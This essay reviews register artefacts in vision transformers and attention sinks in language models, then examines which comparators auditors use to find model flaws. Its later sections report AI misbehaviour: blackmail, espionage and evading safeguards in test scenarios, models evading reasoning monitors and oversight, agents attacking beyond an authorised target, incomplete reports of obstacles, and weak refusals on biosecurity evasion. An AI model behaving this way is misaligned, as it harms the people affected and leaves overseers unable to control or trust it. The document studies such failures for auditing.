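A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, the class token, represents the whole image. As in a language model, attention heads move information between the tokens, and the network outputs one token for each patch. Other programs can use these patch tokens to outline objects or estimate distances. Researchers also make attention maps, which show how much the class token draws on each patch.

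DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, had unusually clean attention maps, and a program called LOST could use its outputs to find objects in photographs. Its successor, DINOv2, did very well on standard tests but poorly with LOST. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to a few patch tokens with very high norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 network, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These tokens appeared as bright specks in the attention maps, usually over plain background.

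Darcet and colleagues found similar artefacts in OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images, and in DeiT-III, which learns from labelled ones. Of the four kinds of network, only the original DINO had none. Within DINOv2, the artefacts appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after the first third of training.

Comparing the tokens within one image easily reveals the artefacts, because they are rare there. Comparing the four kinds of network would make DINO look like the exception. Boorse's reply about location also only partly works here, because at some positions more than 20% of DINOv2's tokens had high norms, and a cut-off two standard deviations from the mean for that position could not flag them all.

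Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what the artefacts contained. The classifiers could identify a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token, but only 22.8% of the time from an artefact. They could name the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from an artefact, but only 17.1% of the time from an ordinary token. The network therefore seemed to be reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, and losing what those patches had contained.

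Darcet and colleagues trained networks with four spare tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image and that the network discards at the end. The registers removed the artefacts from the patches and added less than 2% to the computation.

DINO showed that clean attention maps were possible. On one collection of photographs, LOST scored 61.9 with DINO and 35.3 with DINOv2. But the two networks differ in many ways besides the artefacts, so this comparison could not show what caused the gap. Comparing DINOv2 trained with and without registers was a better test, and registers raised its score to 55.4. The artefacts therefore probably explain about three quarters of the gap.

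The artefacts mattered less for other goals. Registers raised DINOv2's score for dividing an image into labelled regions from 46.6 to 47.9, and its accuracy at classifying whole images from 84.3% to 84.8%. DeiT-III's classification accuracy did not change. LOST's score with OpenCLIP fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, after the artefacts had gone.

### Moving the artefacts without retraining

Retraining a network with registers can change more than the artefacts, because two training runs never produce quite the same network. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, avoided this problem by editing trained networks. In one OpenCLIP network, they found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer seemed to produce the artefacts. They added a blank token to the input, copied these neurons' highest activation to it and set their activation everywhere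 else to zero. The artefact then formed in the added token instead of in the image patches.

With this change, DINOv2's LOST score rose from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a network trained with registers. Its image classification accuracy stayed at 86.3%. But when Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons in OpenCLIP without moving their activity to another token, its classification performance fell by about 20%. The network needs to store this information somewhere, but storing it in image patches causes the harm. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) used the stored information to improve the quality of generated images and their match to the text.

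*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of the original work on more networks. It confirmed that registers remove the artefacts in the largest DINOv2 network, but found that size alone does not explain which networks have artefacts. Some small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III had them, while the small and base versions of DINOv2 did not. The cause of the artefacts is still unknown.

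Their results also cast doubt on whether removing the artefacts improves classification accuracy. Registers raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in all four sizes of DINOv2, including the two that had no artefacts to remove. In at least those two, the gain must come from something else, such as the extra tokens or chance differences between training runs.

For several of their tests, Baxevanakis and colleagues labelled the 2% of tokens with the highest norms as outliers, so even a healthy network would have some. In the small DINOv2 network, these tokens were barely better than others for classifying images (57.0% against 55.6%), but in the largest they were much better (68.3% against 50.0%).

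### Attention sinks in language models

An attention head in a language model computes a score for each token so far and converts the scores into weights. If the scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₜ, the standard conversion, called softmax, gives token *j* the weight

exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₜ))

The head then multiplies each token's value vector, which carries the information the head passes on, by that token's weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to one, so some tokens must receive weight even when none is relevant. In that case, most of the weight usually goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

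The first token's value vector tends to be very short, so a head that attends almost entirely to that token outputs almost nothing. Suppose that vector has length 0.05 and the other value vectors have length 1. If a head puts 95% of its attention weight on the first token, its output is no longer than 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.1.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found sinks in every family of language models they examined, including a model with only 14 million parameters. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, the share of heads with sinks ranged from 77% in GPT2-XL to 99% in Llama 3 8B. When they trained a small model, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then strengthened, so nearly all later checkpoints would have them.

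### The case that sinks are useful

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) begins with an argument that a defender of the statistical account would like. Attention sinks are widespread and arise from training without anyone building them in, so "they must provide an important mechanism for processing the context". That conclusion needs more support, because training also produces artefact tokens in most large vision transformers, and these can do harm.

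But they also describe what sinks might be for. Each attention layer mixes information from different tokens. After many layers, or over a long text, the tokens' representations can become too similar for the model to distinguish. A head that attends mostly to the first token limits this mixing because it adds almost nothing to the other tokens' representations. One head in Google's Gemma 7B, for example, acts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token.

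Barbero and colleagues tested this idea by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the token that marks the start of the text. They also predicted that larger models would need more sinks. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads giving the first token at least 80% of their attention rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

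Removing the sink from a finished model can badly damage its predictions. In one small model trained with the start token always in first place, leaving that token out removed nearly all the sinks and raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. On a typical token, this makes the probability of the correct answer about 130 times smaller. However, the result shows only that this model had come to rely on sinks, and a model that had learned without them might do just as well. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that, even in a finished model, some of the heads that attend mainly to the first token are expendable, although the token itself can be important to the model as a whole.

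### Language models without sinks

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models with another way to keep a head from contributing. They added a gate that multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model calculates from the current token. Numbers near 0 suppress the output. They compared several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

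| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Separate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| Separate, but never less than half open | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The best model had almost no sink, but losing the sink does not explain all of its improvement. Gates that could never close below one half left the sink almost intact and still brought nearly half of the improvement in perplexity and more than half of the improvement on MMLU. Qiu and colleagues attribute such gains to the extra flexibility that a gate adds to the calculation. The rest could come from losing the sink or from being able to close the gate, and these results cannot separate the two.

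The evidence of harm is stronger when developers extend a model to handle longer texts than it saw in training. On a test of finding and using information in texts of 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Before they were extended, the two models scored almost the same (79.8 and 79.5) at 32,000 tokens, a length both had trained on. Sinks may therefore do little harm until someone uses the model in a new way.

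Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained models with 7 billion parameters and found that adding gates reduced the share of sinks from 46.0% to 4.5%, while perplexity went from 10.1 to 10.0. Gates that did not depend on the input left most of the sinks in place. They conclude that sinks are a "learned workaround" for the lack of an input-dependent gate.

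This is compatible with much of what Barbero and colleagues say. Models may well need to limit mixing, but they can also do so by closing a gate. As with the artefacts in vision transformers, the function seems necessary, but models seem able to perform it in other ways.

Later evidence is mixed. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the language model Kimi K3 has gates in all the layers that still use softmax attention, though its developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. In the paper's own models, which had only about a million parameters, gates did not reproduce the published effect, whereas changing the training objective removed most of the sink. It also matters when developers add the gates. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that adding them to finished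 models during fine-tuning worked less well than its own method, a different way of reducing the influence of sinks.

### Removal as a test

Both groups of researchers relied on roughly the same test. Choose a goal, build networks with and without the trait, and keep the data and the amount of computation as similar as possible. If *S* is the score on that goal, the result is

Δ = *S*(without the trait) − *S*(with the trait)

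The trait is a flaw for that goal if Δ is positive, useful if Δ is negative, and neither if Δ is close to zero. The difference has to be larger than a change of seed would produce, so the 0.1 improvement in perplexity that Sun and colleagues found is weak evidence of a gain, though good evidence that losing the sinks did little harm.

Any method of removing a trait may have other effects. The best precaution is a control that makes a similar change but leaves the trait in place, like the gates that never closed below one half. Another is to apply the method to networks that never had the trait, such as the small DINOv2 models that gained from registers anyway. Without these controls, one could easily credit the whole improvement to the trait's removal.

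The test's result doesn't depend on how many other networks have the trait, so the test does not apply a statistical norm. A single well-controlled comparison could show that a trait does harm even if every earlier network had it. Boorse would presumably call both traits normal where they are typical, and could still agree that registers improve a network.

The test measures something closer to efficiency in Hausman's sense, which depends on how likely a system is to achieve a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else, and the design account helps supply it. Darcet and colleagues say that storing information about the whole image is "not bad in itself", and object only to storing it in patch tokens. Their objection assumes that a patch token ought to describe its patch. That matters much more to someone who wants to outline objects than to someone who wants one label for the whole photograph.

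On the selected-effect account, by contrast, if training favoured these neurons because storing information about the whole image reduced the error, then storing it is their function and the loss of local detail is a side effect. Similarly, a head that rests its attention on the first token would be performing its function of staying out of the calculation. Neither is malfunctioning, even where Δ is positive, so the removal test can identify a flaw without showing whether it is a malfunction.

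### When no network lacks the trait

Sometimes a network without the trait is impossible. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers a simple task. When a trigger token appears, the network must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token. At every other position it must output zero.

A single softmax layer that solves this task almost perfectly must put nearly all its weight on the start token at every position except the trigger. If it gave a substantial share to ordinary tokens at those positions, its output could stay near zero only if the value vectors of those tokens were near zero. The layer would then have nothing from which to calculate their average when the trigger arrives. Ran-Milo proves that in a model with several layers, at least one must form a sink at some position. Attention whose weights need not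 sum to one can solve the task perfectly with no sink.

The removal test therefore has no answer for ordinary softmax networks on this task, because any such network without the sink would fail the task. Whether the sink counts as avoidable depends on whether the comparison includes other kinds of attention. If it does, an engineer can ask which design works better overall, but the answer may have little to do with the sink.

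Where there is no such proof, the fact that nobody has built a network without the trait is much weaker evidence that networks need it. A survey of large DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III networks in early 2023 would have found artefacts in all of them, and someone might have concluded that large vision transformers need these artefacts.

Comparing networks that have more or less of the trait can be a misleading way to judge whether it is a flaw. When Sun and colleagues trained standard models at different learning rates, one with sinks in 18.6% of cases had a perplexity of 11.8, while one with sinks in 46.0% had a perplexity of 10.1. Extending a straight line through these two points gives a perplexity of about 12.7 at 4.5%, but the gated model, which had sinks in 4.5% of cases, had a perplexity of 10.0. The poor learning rate had probably both weakened the first model's sinks and made the model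 worse. Someone looking only at the standard models could have wrongly concluded that good language models need sinks.

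## What auditors compare a model with, and which flaws they miss

An auditor here is anyone who checks a model for flaws, inside or outside the company that made it. Few auditors can afford to build a second network without each trait that worries them, so they usually compare the model with something that already exists. Their choice of comparison largely determines which shared flaws they can find.

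| Comparator | A flaw stands out if | A flaw stays hidden if |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers' models | the others do better | the others have it too |
| Disagreement among several models | at least one model answers differently | all of them give the same wrong answer |
| The previous release | it is new or worse than before | the previous release had it |
| The base model before fine-tuning | fine-tuning added it | pretraining put it in both |
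| People | people do better | people make the same mistake |
| A fixed requirement | the model breaks the requirement | no requirement covers it |

The first four comparators take little effort to use, and an auditor can use them before anyone has agreed how good a model ought to be. But they have the same weakness as Boorse's account, because they can't reveal a flaw shared by everything in the comparison. The last two take their standard from outside the class of models.

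Many audits use one standard to decide whether a response is a failure and another to decide whether the failure rate is bad. For example, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, they looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse. GPT-4.1 stood out because other models did better. If every model had been jailbroken equally often, the results would still have shown the failure rate, but an auditor who looked only at the ranking would have seen nothing unusual.

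### Five models that share most of their errors

Looking for disagreement between models is attractive because it needs no answer key. An auditor can run several models on thousands of questions and read only the answers that differ.

Suppose five models each get 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong. On 60 questions, all five give the same wrong answer. Each model's other 40 errors fall on the remaining questions, independently of the other models' errors. An auditor who checks only questions on which the models disagree never looks at the 60 shared errors, which are 60% of each model's mistakes. A majority vote also gets those 60 questions wrong, so its error rate is about 6%, which isn't much better than a single model's 10%.

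If the errors were independent, all five models would be wrong on 0.1⁵ of the questions, or one in 100,000, and would give the same wrong answer on at most that many. The majority vote would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

Adding more models of the same kind gives the auditor more questions to read without exposing any of the 60 shared errors. Five models disagree on about 184 of the 1,000 questions, but a hundred such models would disagree on about 928. The auditor would then skip only the 72 or so questions on which all the models agree, and 60 of those are the shared errors. In practice, many questions are so easy that no model fails them, so unanimous answers are usually more trustworthy than in this example. Adding one model of a different kind would help more. If it correctly answered 30 of the 60 questions that the original models all get wrong, the auditor would miss at most 30%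 of each original model's errors.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the versions produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again, now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

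The reliability claimed for the method depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a twenty-eighth program, which had already been run on several million tests.

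The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 cases with more than one failure.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. All the common faults in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one group of classmates. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them either. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make the same mistakes there.

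The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little experience outside their degrees. The count of 1,255 also overstates how often comparison would miss a failure, because two programs could fail on the same case with different wrong outputs, which a comparison would catch. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so comparing all 27 would have revealed every failure that Knight and Leveson recorded. An engineer with only two or three versions would be less well protected.

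The experiment could not have detected a fault shared by all 28 programs. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that such a fault was possible but thought it very unlikely.

### Models that mark other models

An auditor can also ask one model to mark another's answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. They measured the similarity of each pair with a refined version of κ, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each option.

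All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

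The judges did not necessarily favor models for being similar to them. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its existing information, so it will probably accept a false answer that it would also have given. Using another company's model as the judge therefore isn't enough if the two models make the same mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty did not seem to explain much of this. Kim and colleagues' later analysis of the Helm leaderboard suggests the same trend, although it used a different measure and so was not a strict replication. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, and the models are now old. If the trend has continued, disagreements among the best models reveal a shrinking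 share of their errors, at a time when people find those errors hardest to spot themselves.

### The previous release

Developers can easily compare a new model with its predecessor because they already have the old tests and scores. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An auditor who looked only at the latest scores might not have known that this behaviour had got worse.

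Outside testers caught a more dangerous change in the same model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing whether the model refuses to help evade screening meant to prevent biological misuse. With the separate filters around the model switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every request. The versions with all their production safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would probably have stopped these requests. But the comparison with earlier models revealed that a layer of protection was missing in time for OpenAI to restore it.

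A finding of "about the same as GPT-6 Astra" is less reassuring about flaws that GPT-6 Astra already had. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI conceded in its launch material that GPT-6 Astra still sometimes tried to evade human oversight. A successor that tried to evade oversight equally often would pass the comparison.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose an auditor compares each release of a model only with the previous one, and ignores any increase in the failure rate of up to one percentage point because repeated tests vary by about that much. The rate could rise from 2% to 12% over ten releases without the auditor flagging any of them. Comparing each release with the first one as well would reveal the increase.

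### The European rule on similar models

European regulation also uses comparison with an earlier model. Developers can choose to follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to meet some of their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models and their "systemic risks", such as helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control.

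Appendix 2, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer has to make this case separately for each systemic risk. The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
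2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick tests of general abilities and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
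3. There are no known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has risen.

A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to arrange for independent outsiders to evaluate it for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to monitor it for that risk afterwards. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model, but it must still explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions.

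This can be a sensible way to save effort. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and releases all three. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, repeating every outside test on Sonnet may add little.

Several safeguards limit the danger from inherited flaws. The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. If someone discovers an unacceptable risk in the reference model, it can no longer serve as a reference, and the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. A model that used the exemptions has apparently not completed the full assessment, so it probably could not become the reference for the next model. This should prevent the gradual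 decline over ten releases described above.

However, these safeguards depend on what developers know or can reasonably foresee. If nobody has noticed a flaw in the reference model, a new model with the same flaw can satisfy every condition, and the exemption removes some of the outsiders most likely to find it. The tests in the second condition measure abilities, whereas flattery and evading oversight are tendencies, so shared tendencies matter only if the developer already has some reason to worry about them. The provision seems weakest for reference models from before July 2025, which need not have gone through the full assessment. But those models are now so far behind that a new frontier model would score too high to use them as its reference.

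### The base model and the fine-tuned one

Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. The simplest kind compares their behaviour, as OpenAI did when it found that GPT-4 lost much of its calibration in post-training. Researchers can also compare the models' internal activations. They run the same text through both models, train a single sparse autoencoder on the activations from both, and look for features that only the fine-tuned model uses.

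Matching neurons is easier here than between separately trained networks, and researchers have less to examine. If training on people's preferences had created a feature for agreeing with the user, researchers might find it among a few new features instead of searching through 100,000.

SecureBio made a related comparison when it tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra from the same checkpoint with different safeguards, including an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. This kind of comparison shows what the safeguards add.

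Diffing a fine-tuned model against its base model cannot single out a flaw that pretraining put into both. If the base model learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from web pages and fine-tuning left it alone, both models have it. But diffing can reveal a flaw that every developer's fine-tuning introduces, because the base models lack it. In this respect it is better than comparing two released models, which would both have the flaw.

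### People as the comparator

Comparing models with people is useful because people do not descend from any base model. Such comparisons showed that nearly all image classifiers were vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that 11 models were much more flattering than human advisers. Under the European Commission's code, developers must report how a model's scores compare with human baselines, where applicable.

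People are a poor standard for finding mistakes they share with the model. Spiro's comparison, for example, suggested that language models and human forecasters were biased in similar directions. People may also be unable to judge an answer that would take an expert a month to check. And reaching human level on one test may be weak evidence about a model's other flaws. The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra matched people on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, even though it occasionally tried to evade oversight.

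### Requirements that most models fail

Auditors who hold models to a fixed requirement can find fault with all of them, including the best. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models, from itself and other developers, in fictional scenarios that threatened the models' goals or continued existence. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that models which would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose to blackmail people, help with corporate espionage or evade safeguards. The researchers found such misbehaviour consistently across developers, and took it as a sign that the risk was more fundamental and did not come from one company's methods alone.

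The 96% is the highest rate of blackmail among the 16 models, so it doesn't show how the others behaved. But a requirement that a model never blackmail anyone doesn't depend on how many models do. A cut-off two standard deviations below the mean, however, could have classified at most three of the 16 as malfunctioning.

The main criticism is that the scenarios were artificial. Anthropic itself emphasised that it designed them to force the models to act in certain ways, so the rates do not estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. A defender of the statistical account could also say that such a scenario is not a typical occasion, which is why Jeong withdrew his diagnosis of Mistral 7B. I think this is a fair reason not to call the models diseased in Boorse's sense, but a weak reason to ignore the result, because people also want to know what a model will do on rare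 occasions, just as they test fire alarms with artificial smoke.

A more serious limitation of fixed tests is that they find only the flaws somebody thought to test for. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The test exposed a serious flaw in the older model, but only after the break-in had shown OpenAI what to look for.

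GPT-6 Astra also had a related flaw despite passing that test. OpenAI found that Astra models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. In the same assessment, OpenAI describes Astra as less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. An auditor who saw only that comparison would have had no reason to check whether Astra could evade monitors.

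One partial remedy is to let testers explore a model without a fixed list of failures to look for. Developers who follow the European code must include such open-ended testing, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours". But testers may struggle to recognise a flaw if every model they have used shares it.

### Measuring which mix finds most

Researchers could look for the best mix of comparators by planting flaws and testing which teams of auditors find them. They could take a dozen separately trained base models and plant some flaws in a single model and others in all of them, using pretraining data for some flaws and fine-tuning for the rest. The teams would not know the flaws, and would get equal budgets but different comparators. Comparing the models with one another should work well for flaws in a single model and badly for flaws in all of them. If it found both kinds equally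 well, the objection would have little practical importance for auditing.

Somebody has already thought of every planted flaw, so this trial would probably favour fixed tests. Researchers could correct for that by collecting flaws that people discovered only after a model's release. For each flaw, they would take the model as it was before release and ask auditors who had not heard of the flaw to look for problems in the model, using each comparator. Such auditors might be hard to find for the most famous cases.

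The overlap between two methods also gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of animals in a wood from two rounds of trapping. If one method finds 30 flaws, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is

30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together, the two methods have found 38 different flaws, so about 12 remain to be found. But this estimate assumes that a flaw found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If both methods compare models with other models, both will miss flaws that nearly all models share, and the estimate will be too low. Pairing one such method with open-ended testing by people should give a better estimate, because the two are less likely to miss the same flaws.
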